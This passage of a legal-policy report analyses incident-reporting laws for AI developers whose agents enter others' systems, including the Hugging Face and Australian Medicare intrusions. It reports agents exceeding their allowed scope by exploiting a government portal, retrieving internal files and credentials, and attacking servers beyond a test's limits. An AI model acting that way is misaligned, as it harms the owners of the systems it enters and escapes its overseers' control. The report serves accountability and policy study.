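CIRCIA covers only incidents that occur "without lawful authority", and it excludes those that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. A developer might argue that its own software can't break into its own network without authorisation. The exclusion allows companies to hire people to test their defences without reporting each success, and it also fits a hacking test in which an agent stays within its limits. However, OpenAI's prompts told agents to use only one specified flaw, and a developer that asks an agent to attack one program has not specifically requested that it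 take over the server that supplies its software.

The developer should therefore work out what the agents could reach from each machine they controlled. If a stolen credential opens a database of customer records, the developer has to find out whether an agent used the credential and which records it saw. If the agents reached protected defence information, the 72-hour contract clause applies. A listed developer also has to decide whether the damage to its own business is material. Since research systems often hold unreleased models, the damage could be material even if no customer lost any data.

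A developer's report about its own loss may also reveal the intrusion elsewhere. OpenAI could hardly have described how agents misused its package server without mentioning that they then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. But this works only if the developer's own systems were harmed enough to trigger a report. If an agent gets out through an internet connection that someone left open by mistake, it may not damage the developer's systems, and the developer may have nothing to report.

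### The duties in two cases

The table covers two cases in which a developer's agent enters a third party's system without damaging the developer's own systems or products. The agent takes no personal data in the first case and exposes the third party's customer records in the second. The last two columns show who has to report.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | No personal data taken | Customer records exposed |
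|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Covered company that experiences the incident | CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Organisation entered, if covered and the incident is substantial | Same |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed company that experiences the incident | SEC, in a public filing | Four business days after finding the incident material | Organisation entered, if listed and the incident is material | Same, but a finding of materiality is more likely |
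| State data-breach laws | Owner of the personal information; a company that stores it tells the owner | People concerned and often a state official | Varies; 30 days for notice to people in California | Usually nobody | Organisation entered, if the records contain the listed kinds of information |
| Defence contract clause | Contractor whose system holds protected defence information | Department of War | 72 hours from discovery | Organisation entered, if it is such a contractor and the incident affects that system | Same; customer records alone are not enough |
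| GDPR Article 33 | Controller | Data protection authority | 72 hours from awareness | Nobody, unless the agent viewed personal data | Organisation entered, unless risk to people is unlikely |
| GDPR Article 34 | Controller | People concerned | Without undue delay | Nobody, unless the agent viewed personal data and the risk is high | Organisation entered, if the risk is high |
| NIS2 | Covered organisation whose services the incident affects | National authority or response team | 24 hours, 72 hours, then one month after the 72-hour notice | Organisation entered, if covered and the incident is significant | Same |
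| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of the product | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or one month after the 72-hour notice for a severe incident | Maker of any covered software whose flaw the agent exploited | Same |

Companies cannot yet make all these reports in one place. ENISA opened a single platform on 11 September, but it handles only reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission has proposed one EU entry point for several laws. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, governments prefer an entry point in each member state, with an EU-level information point alongside.

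The governments' position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October, is not law. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted on 24 November that negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament adopted its own position. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the same proposal would extend the GDPR's 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and require notice to the authority only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. Until it passes, companies should follow the current rules.

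The United States has no common portal either. But under CIRCIA, according to National Law Review, a company will not have to report to CISA if it has reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA.

### What can go unreported

None of the laws in the table requires the AI developer to report merely because its agent entered a stranger's system. If OpenAI had recognised the shared credentials on 20 July and told nobody, its silence about Hugging Face would not have broken any of these laws. It would still have had to check the frontier AI laws, its contracts and any duty arising from the damage to its own systems.

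The gap matters most when the organisation that was broken into has noticed nothing, as happened in at least two of the intrusions by Anthropic's models. Under most of these laws, the organisation's deadline to report starts only when it becomes aware of the incident or reasonably believes that it happened. The developer may have a record of every command and still have no duty to report. A manufacturer's duty to report an exploited flaw in purchased software may not help either, because the manufacturer has to learn of the exploitation first.

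The gap also affects the quality of the reports that companies file. CIRCIA requires a company to include any identifying information it has about whoever it believes is responsible. A report on the Hugging Face intrusion filed on 16 July would have described an unknown attacker, because Hugging Face did not learn the source until OpenAI contacted it four days later. Hugging Face could then have updated its report, but only because OpenAI chose to contact it.

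A developer can voluntarily report an incident to CISA through its portal. MeriTalk reports that since 9 November, CISA's form has included more detailed questions about hacking techniques, malware and insider threats. In the EU, Article 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets anyone voluntarily report a flaw, an incident affecting a product or a near miss to a national response team or ENISA. If a developer reports a flaw that its agent exploited, the response team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay.

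The EU's new platform doesn't yet take these voluntary reports, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), so the developer has to contact a response team or ENISA directly. Under the act, reporting alone does not increase a company's liability, and a voluntary report creates no extra obligations for it. But the protection against extra obligations does not limit criminal investigations, so a voluntary report does not give the developer immunity.

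### The case for a duty on the source

Lawmakers had good reasons to put these duties on the breached organisation. Intruders are usually criminals or foreign intelligence services, which will not report their own intrusions. The organisation knows which services failed and whose records it held, and often only it has the contact details of the people it needs to warn. Breach laws also give companies a reason to protect data, because a company that loses it must disclose the loss publicly.

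These reasons justify requiring the organisation whose systems were entered to report, but they don't justify exempting a known source that is a functioning company with lawyers and good records. Environmental law already requires the source of an accident to report it. Under CERCLA, the US law on hazardous spills, the person in charge of a facility must notify the federal government immediately after learning of a release above a set amount, even if the neighbours haven't noticed it.

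A developer can also see connections between victims. If one agent enters ten companies, each company may see a minor incident below its reporting threshold, while the developer can see all ten. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told MeriTalk that "one organization's detection is another's protection", which is a good argument for hearing from whoever detects the intrusion first.

One objection is that developers already tell the organisations their agents enter, as OpenAI told Hugging Face. But notice can come late, as it did for Australia's government, and it depends most on the developer's goodwill when the facts are embarrassing.

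A company may also worry that prosecutors could use a compulsory report against it. US companies have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, although the employees who prepare a report do. CERCLA bars prosecutors from using a spill notice in a criminal case against the person who gave it, unless the case is for making a false statement. Lawmakers could copy this protection without giving the developer immunity for the intrusion itself, because prosecutors could still use evidence they obtained independently.

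Extra paperwork is another concern. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), commenters on CIRCIA feared a flood of low-impact reports and objected to giving CISA sensitive information from "victim companies". A badly drafted reporting duty on the source could add to those reports. If "source" meant any machine that sent hostile traffic, for example, the duty would fall on another victim, the owner of the Modal machine that OpenAI's agents used.

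A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It would apply to a company that ran an agent and reasonably believes that the agent entered another organisation's systems without permission. The company would promptly tell that organisation and one government agency which systems the agent entered, when, and what it took, but would not have to say what caused the incident. The affected organisation would keep its existing duties, because the company usually can't tell whose records were in a database or how much harm their exposure might do.

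## Deciding when the clock starts while the cause is uncertain

Most reporting deadlines start when the company learns something about an intrusion, and rarely when the intrusion happens. Each law words this trigger differently. A developer that hasn't settled on a cause mainly needs to work out whether the clock starts once it knows that something happened, or only once it also knows that its own model was involved. Deadlines under privacy, cybersecurity and securities laws mostly depend only on what the developer knows about the event. Those under the AI laws in effect also depend on what it knows about the model's involvement, although a well-founded suspicion is usually enough.

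### What each trigger requires a company to know

The GDPR's reporting period starts when a company "becomes aware" of a personal data breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company does not have to know who was responsible. If a stranger claims to have hacked the company and demands a ransom, the company becomes aware when it checks its systems and confirms the attack, even if the stranger remains anonymous.

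The board first allows a short investigation to establish whether a breach occurred, but expects it to begin as soon as possible. A company that has confirmed a breach can't wait until it has measured the damage. A note on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, warns that companies probably cannot extend the 72-hour deadline by continuing to investigate and assess the risk.

Under the SEC's rule, a listed company has four business days to report an incident after it "determines" that the incident is material. The SEC has said that a company should not delay this decision because it needs to investigate further. Materiality depends on how much the incident matters to investors, so the cause matters only indirectly. For example, a break-in at a research server may look minor until the company learns that its own unreleased model was responsible and that it will have to postpone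 the release. That finding could make the incident material and start the clock.

"Reasonable belief" appears in CIRCIA and in the New York and Illinois AI laws. In its 2024 proposal for the CIRCIA rule, CISA expected companies to reach a reasonable belief after a preliminary analysis that took hours, not days, and was done by technical experts rather than executives. Under CIRCIA, the belief concerns an event on the company's own systems. Under the two state laws, it concerns a critical safety incident, defined by what a frontier model did or what someone did to it. A developer can hardly believe that such an incident has occurred without believing that its model was involved.

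The Illinois deadline starts when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The start therefore depends on the facts the developer holds, whether or not its managers have formed that belief.

New York Governor Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), counted the 72 hours only from the developer's "determination", which would have let a company delay the deadline by delaying its decision. The final text, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), adds reasonable belief as an alternative. A developer might argue that the "or" between the two lets it choose the later one, but that reading would make the addition almost pointless, since a company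 nearly always learns the facts before it makes a determination.

California's deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", but SB 53 does not define discovery. In ordinary use, discovering something suggests more than suspecting it. But the text on Counsel Stack allows developers to amend a report, which suggests that the legislature expected some first reports to be incomplete. A cautious developer would treat the incident as discovered once it thinks its model was probably involved.

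The EU's Code of Practice, in the copy published as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, addresses the cause most directly, because its clock starts when the company becomes aware that the model was involved. The company doesn't need to know why the model acted or whether a person told it to, so the clock can start while the company is still working out whether a customer misused the model or the model acted on its own.

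The Code applies the phrase "suspect with reasonable likelihood" to whether the model caused the harm, but the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that the model was involved. A company that only suspects involvement could argue that its five days have not begun. That reading would make the phrase nearly redundant, because a company that knows its model was inside the victim's systems will seldom doubt that the model contributed to the harm. It is safer to count the five days from the point of reasonable suspicion.

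A company and its regulators can also disagree about what the company became aware of. After the German wiki episode, OpenAI claimed that nobody had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that the company had signed one, the Code. The objection is fair only if the episode was a serious incident, and a company that had filed it as a research finding may never have asked whether it was. The article also relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks. Someone should therefore check every unexpected action outside the sandbox against the reporting laws, whichever team finds it.

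### An invented incident, day by day

The following incident is invented. On day 0, a Monday in 2027, a hosting company tells an AI developer that someone has broken into its servers from an internet address that belongs to the developer. On day 3, the developer's engineers find the intruder's commands in the logs of one of their test servers. They also see that the intruder used the server to copy records of European customers, for which the developer is the controller. On day 5, they judge it 60% likely that their own model is responsible. On day 9, they recover the complete record of the test, which confirms that the model was responsible.

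Suppose also that the developer's shares trade on a US exchange, that it has signed the Code, that CIRCIA is in force and covers it, and that, if the model was responsible, the intrusion counts as both a critical safety incident and a serious incident. The middle columns show when each report would be due if the deadline ran from day 0, when the first news of the event arrived, or from day 9, when the cause was confirmed. The last column applies the more cautious reading of each law's wording.

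| Report | What starts the deadline | Due if it runs from day 0 | Due if it runs from day 9 | Due on a cautious reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 72 hours | Awareness of the data breach | Day 3 | Day 12 | Day 6 (from day 3) |
| CIRCIA, 72 hours | Reasonable belief that the event occurred | Day 3 | Day 12 | Day 6 (from day 3) |
| SEC, four business days | Decision that the event is material | Day 4 | Day 15 | Day 9 (if the company decides on day 3) |
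| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief in a critical safety incident | Day 3 | Day 12 | Day 8 (from day 5) |
| EU Code, five days | Awareness of the model's involvement | Day 5 | Day 14 | Day 10 (from day 5) |
| California, 15 days | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Day 15 | Day 24 | Day 20 (from day 5) |

Counting from day 0 would be too strict, because the 72-hour reports would fall due on the day the engineers found the match, and until then the developer had only a stranger's complaint. If every deadline ran from day 9 instead, each day spent confirming the cause would postpone the reports by a day, which would reward slow investigation. On the cautious reading, the developer has to send five of its reports, to privacy, cybersecurity and state AI authorities and to investors, by the day it confirms the cause.

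The New York and Illinois date could be earlier still. None of these laws sets a percentage for reasonable belief, but at 60% the developer thinks its model was more likely involved than not, and it would struggle to argue that this belief is unreasonable. If the evidence behind the 60% was already in the logs on day 3, and the engineers spent two days debating it, a regulator could say that the 72 hours ended on day 6. The developer's best answer to that is a dated record of who learned each fact and when.

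The simplest course is to work to the earliest deadline. The developer could write one account of the facts, send the relevant parts to the privacy regulator and CISA by day 6, and file with the AI regulators at the same time instead of waiting for their later deadlines.

### Writing a first report before the cause is known

Intelligence analysts have long had to report judgements they couldn't yet prove. According to National Intelligence University, the flawed 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded by requiring reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, which led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a standard from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The directive's methods suit an incident report well, though it doesn't bind companies.

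ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. In the invented case, the presence of the same commands in both companies' logs is an observation, while the claim that the model issued them is an inference. The report should put observations first, with the time and source of each, because the hosting company and the authorities can use them even if the inference is wrong.

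The directive also requires analysts to consider plausible alternatives and identify what would change their view. On day 5, the developer's 60% estimate covers two possibilities that the law may treat very differently: the model acted on its own, or a person told it to attack. The table gives a hypothetical assessment that separates them.

| Explanation | Probability | ICD 203 term | What would make it more likely |
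|---|---|---|---|
| The model attacked without instructions to do so | 50% | Roughly even chance | A complete record of the test with no such instruction |
| A person told the model to attack | 10% | Very unlikely | An instruction in the prompt or in a message sent during the test |
| An outsider controlled the test server with a stolen password | 25% | Unlikely | A login from an unfamiliar device before the attack |
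| Something else, such as instructions planted in material the model read | 15% | Very unlikely | Commands that none of the other explanations accounts for |

The terms come from a fixed scale: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%). ICD 203 has a second set of terms for the same ranges, such as "probable" for "likely", and strongly discourages mixing the two sets.

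A report should state a probability as a number as well as a word. In University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), an internet survey mostly of undergraduates, the median respondent took "likely" to mean 70%. A developer that wrote "likely" to mean 60% would be following the scale but would still slightly mislead many readers. In an online experiment using ICD 203's terms, readers' interpretations matched the standard 66% of the time when the numerical range appeared in brackets beside the word, and 32% when they had no guide.

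Probability differs from confidence, which describes how good the evidence behind the estimate is. A developer might put the chance at 60% after reading two of forty relevant log files, or after reading all forty and finding evidence on both sides. In the first case, reading more files could change the figure a lot. ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The guide *expressing confidence*, written for people who exchange data on cyber threats, notes that shared reports often have no overall confidence level.

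Suppose the developer's first draft on day 5 contains this sentence:

> Our model autonomously broke into the hosting company's servers.

The draft treats two open questions, who did it and on whose instruction, as settled. A calibrated version would be:

> Our model likely (about 60%) carried out the intrusion, and there is a roughly even chance (about 50%) that it did so without instructions from anyone.

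The developer should then state its confidence in a separate sentence, such as "Our confidence in these estimates is low because we have not recovered the complete record of the test." If the evidence differs between explanations, each needs its own confidence level. For example, the developer might have high confidence in its estimate for the stolen password if it has already checked most of the login records.

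These percentages are judgements, and few developers have handled enough incidents to know how often something they call 60% likely turns out to be true. Having two or three responders make separate estimates before comparing them helps, since a wide spread is itself worth reporting. But the difficulty doesn't excuse a company for writing only that it can't rule anything out. Under ICD 203, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

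The official forms have room for all this but seldom require it. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the items that Illinois requires. They match California's and do not include the cause. The developer can put its estimates in the "short and plain statement" of what happened.

The developer should also state in its first report when the next one will come. Under the Code, updates continue every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The Code's glossary defines that as when the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks, so confirming the cause on day 9 would not end the duty to send updates. California and New York set no schedule for amended reports, so the developer must choose its own date. In the invented case, it might promise an update on day 12, or sooner if it recovers the test record.

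That update should state what changed and why, for example, "On day 5 we put this at 60%; the recovered record now shows that the model issued the commands." Otherwise, readers may suspect that the company has changed its story. Readers had some reason to wonder about this in the Hugging Face case, where the public estimate rose from one or two agents to about 700.

### Reporting early or late

The main danger of an early report is naming the wrong party. After malware disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, some early analyses linked it to North Korean hackers. The malware's makers had planted false clues, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by blaming a customer whose account an outsider had taken over. Investigators might then spend days on an innocent person while the intruder deleted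 evidence.

A company may also worry that its statements will be used against it in court. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI publicly called the Hugging Face attack evidence of what agents can do "without proper safeguards". It also reports that California accuses the company of testing models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. The state's lawyers could find OpenAI's phrase useful, though the article doesn't say that the lawsuit relies on it.

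OpenAI used the phrase in public, so withholding an official report would not have kept the phrase from the state. The safer course is to report on time and leave out conclusions about fault. act legal compares the EU's no-admission principle to the GDPR, under which reporting a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions. A US court would not have to follow that principle. Making a knowingly false statement to federal officials can be a crime, but an honest estimate that is labeled as an estimate is not a knowing falsehood just because it turns out to be wrong.

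Late reports mostly harm other people. Until the hosting company knows which passwords the intruder took, anyone who has them can use them again. Evidence also disappears. The Code's recitals warn that relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. Cloud and network companies routinely delete old connection records, and nobody will ask them to stop until someone reports that the records matter.

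To compare these risks, suppose, again with invented figures, that waiting from day 5 to day 9 causes $1 million of harm if the model was responsible. If the model was not responsible, a report that names it as the cause does $2 million of harm. A report that gives the 60% estimate and lists the alternatives does only $300,000 of harm in that case, because investigators keep investigating other causes.

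| Choice | Cost if the model was responsible (60%) | Cost if it was not (40%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until day 9 | $1 million | $0 | $600,000 |
| Report on day 5 and name the model as the cause | $0 | $2 million | $800,000 |
| Report on day 5 with a stated probability | $0 | $300,000 | $120,000 |

With these figures, a report that names the model is worth sending early only if the developer is more than 67% sure, while a report that states a probability is worth sending early if the developer is more than about 23% sure. Much of the apparent tradeoff between speed and accuracy therefore depends on how the developer words the report.

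The calculation assumes that waiting does no harm if the model was not responsible, but the hosting company needs the list of stolen passwords no matter who took them. It treats confirmation on day 9 as fixed, although an early report can bring it sooner, as when OpenAI and Hugging Face found their match by comparing evidence. It assigns a monetary value to the harm of wrongly accusing someone, which money may not repair, and it ignores the attention agencies would lose to weak reports if many companies sent them. It also can't justify missing a legal deadline, so it helps only in deciding whether to report sooner than the law requires.

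The calculation also doesn't show who bears each cost. The hosting company bears most of the cost of delay, while the developer bears much of the cost of a mistaken report. A developer that counted only its own losses might put the cost of delay at $100,000 instead of $1 million. Waiting would then have an expected cost of $60,000, half that of reporting with a stated probability, so the developer would stay silent until day 9.

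## Telling the organisation whose systems were entered

Under most laws, the developer decides whether to tell an organisation that an agent has entered its systems. The fullest record of such a notice going wrong comes from Australia. On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about an intrusion by one of OpenAI's agents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) builds a timeline from these documents.

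### The Medicare intrusion

The agent was doing a research task, not a hacking test. According to OpenAI's statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length, the agent, an experimental model, had to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. The model was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

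The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by another agency, Services Australia, where researchers look up aggregate figures on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and used it to read source code and internal files. OpenAI says the agent was still looking for the spending figure.

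OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age. The case therefore matters more for how long the agency went without knowing than for the damage. Times in the table are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
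| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin testing whether the weakness is real | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm it, and the agency tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
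| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it from New York, where it is still 23 September | 97 |

Press reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, usually put the gap between intrusion and notice at 84 days. That figure runs from 18 June, the US date of the intrusion, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days when both dates are given in the same time zone.

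OpenAI apparently did not know about the intrusion for the first 54 of those days. It found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face incident. It then waited at least 29 days before telling Services Australia. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* dates the discovery to July in one place and mid-August in another, but mid-August fits the tabled documents better.

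The 29-day delay is the hardest part to defend. OpenAI had its own record of the run, so it did not have to puzzle over who was responsible, as it had in July. It also knew of a weakness that let an outsider run commands on a government server without a password, and the weakness was still there when Services Australia checked on 15 September. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has claimed that the time between a flaw being detected and being exploited has shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if the true figure is many times longer, 29 days was a long time to leave the agency unaware.

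According to TechRadar, OpenAI now concedes it should have shared its early findings sooner and sent the agencies regular updates. That suggests it held the message back while it checked the details. Checking was reasonable, but the agency didn't need them to take the portal offline. A short warning in mid-August would have let the agency act, and a fuller account in September would have given OpenAI time to check.

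### A tip-off to a public mailbox

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. In the opening, quoted by TechRadar, OpenAI described "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". Further down, it explained that a model had run instructions on the server, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

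OpenAI presented the intrusion as a flaw that somebody ought to look into, which probably did more harm than the cheerful tone that TechRadar emphasises. The agency's staff treated it as a flaw too. After the weekend, the head of cybersecurity gave colleagues "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability", and his team began confirming that the flaw existed. A first line stating that an OpenAI model had broken into the server in June would have given them reason to start an incident response that afternoon. A busy reader could easily have missed the significance of the intrusion, although OpenAI did not conceal it.

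Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government and that the channel it used was also unacceptable. According to Tom's Hardware, he said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged to him that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

OpenAI had better routes than an email to a public inbox. HeadTopics reports that Marles had met Altman about a week before the email. Nothing made public shows that Altman knew of the intrusion by then, though his security team had recorded it in August. Services Australia has a 24-hour cyber operations centre. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning, when a phone call to that centre would have reached someone on duty.

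The government was also at fault. Gallagher admitted that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes. They took 35 and a half hours to find the email. The news then took another four days to reach the national cyber centre and four more to reach the Prime Minister's office. By then, some government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

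Still, the Prime Minister's office heard of the intrusion 92 days after it happened, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent anything. If OpenAI had written within 72 hours of making its internal record, and the government had still taken nine days to pass the news on, the office would have heard by 24 August.

### Facts that changed after the first notice

On 10 September OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. On 28 September OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology to the country. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* quotes the company's revised account, in which the model "ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files".

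This was the most important correction. An agency that believes an intruder saw no credentials may leave them unchanged, and anyone who obtained a copy could keep using them. OpenAI corrected itself publicly 18 days after the email, though it may have done so privately sooner. The phrase "no evidence" is risky in a first notice because it can mean either that the company searched thoroughly and found nothing or that it hasn't finished searching, and recipients tend to assume the first. A developer that is still checking should say which records it has checked and advise the recipient to change its credentials anyway.

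OpenAI and Services Australia agree that the agent wrote at least one file to the server, though early coverage also treated this as an open question. In September, Albanese relayed a statement by Services Australia that the agent had written files, and Tom's Hardware described the claim as still under investigation. OpenAI's email had already mentioned one small test file, and its later apology refers to "files". It is less clear how many files the agent wrote and whether any of them affected the portal.

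The number of affected websites changed too. On the day of the announcement, Marles said that the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. OpenAI's apology gave a less reassuring account of those sites. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of what they retrieved should have been accessible. The public tool of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau had returned system settings and logs. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents had tried and failed to get past access controls. OpenAI later added a fifth site, which holds records of past fires in New South Wales national parks. According to TechRadar, a model had written queries there to work out details of a database that the service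 did not mean to expose.

Marles spoke within days of ministers hearing the news, and he may have been repeating what officials had told him. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the government one list of every site its agents touched. The list should include sites they failed to enter, since an organisation that resisted an attack still benefits from knowing what the attacker tried.

### What the Australian inquiries have produced

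Albanese announced a taskforce to review how the government handles such incidents. He also announced a forensic investigation into what had happened and which other systems were affected, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber-defence agency. The government also sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police.

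The taskforce's work became a "rapid review", which the Prime Minister's department ran with five other bodies, including Services Australia. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not publish the findings or the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so the public does not know what the review concluded about OpenAI or about Services Australia, which helped conduct it. The release also omitted the results of the forensic investigation.

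The police had not opened an investigation. HeadTopics reports that the police told a parliamentary inquiry they had received no formal report of a crime. The same article says the agent broke no current law. That may be the government's view, but no court has considered it, and in September Marles had said officials were still working out whether the agent had broken the law. Criminal liability would depend partly on what people at OpenAI intended or knew.

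No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia or anyone else. The Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* (Computertrends) states that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Australia's reporting duties follow the pattern of the American and European laws. The Privacy Act requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold, and another law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks on their own assets. Neither was written for a company whose software entered somebody else's server, and nobody has found that the agent took personal information.

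That is likely to change, though the headlines go further than the law does so far. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports the government as saying that AI companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The recommendation, however, is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". As EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, it creates no duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

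According to HeadTopics, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, and national AI standards due by the end of 2026 are to prescribe a proper way of giving notice. Prescribing the method may prove as useful as the deadline, because a developer could satisfy a rule that only required a report within 72 hours by emailing an inbox that nobody checks at the weekend.

OpenAI has not opposed any of this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in October before parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, where Anthropic also gave evidence. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon apologised and described new internal measures. Computertrends reports that both companies told parliament they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents.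 A clear rule would also bind their competitors and spare the two companies from having to defend each decision about timing.

OpenAI says it has also cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, so models there now read stored copies of web pages. It claims its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare activity and paged staff for an urgent review. If that is right, discovery would have taken hours instead of 54 days. The claim rests on OpenAI's word, and faster detection would not by itself have shortened the 29 days after discovery.

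### Organisations that had noticed nothing

Services Australia seems not to have known that an agent had been in its portal until it read OpenAI's email. The same was true of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July, when it disclosed three intrusions dating back as far as April.

A notice has to do more when the recipient has not detected the intrusion than when it is already investigating. Hugging Face had been investigating for days when OpenAI contacted it on 20 July, and could match the stolen credentials the same day. Services Australia had no findings of its own to compare with the notice. It had to decide whether the sender was genuine and then whether the flaw was real, which it confirmed only on the fifth day. It may also have had fewer records left to examine, since many organisations keep detailed logs for only a few weeks or months. After a delay of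 83 days, a recipient may no longer have the records it would need to check the developer's account.

Anthropic had not reached the third organisation when it published. Any developer could have this problem, because small companies often have no security contact and may ignore a stranger who claims to have hacked them by accident. A national cybersecurity agency can pass on the message, and its email is more likely to be taken seriously than one from an unknown company. If that fails too, publishing without naming the organisation may be the least bad choice, provided the account doesn't reveal a weakness that hasn't been fixed.

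OpenAI had far more notices to send. In late September it disclosed that its agents had also accessed data from some US government websites, and Reuters reported that it had alerted more than 100 groups in all. Reviewing old records tends to produce notices in batches. If a company waits until the review is complete, it delays telling the organisations it identified early. It should instead notify each organisation as soon as it has identified it, starting with those whose security weakness is still unfixed or whose credentials an agent took.

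OpenAI says it is working on proposals for how developers should report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A government channel would help with incidents like these, since one report could reach many agencies. It would be less useful to a private company whose systems an agent had entered, unless the government committed to passing the warning on.

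### OpenAI's framework and its slow track

OpenAI published its voluntary framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia and eight days before the Australian public heard of the intrusion. None of the six reports that came with the framework mentioned Australia.

Under the framework described in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any OpenAI employee can flag a case. The company's safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish, and put the case on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may need to notify a third party, go on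 a "slow track" with no fixed timetable. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible" for cases that affect a third party.

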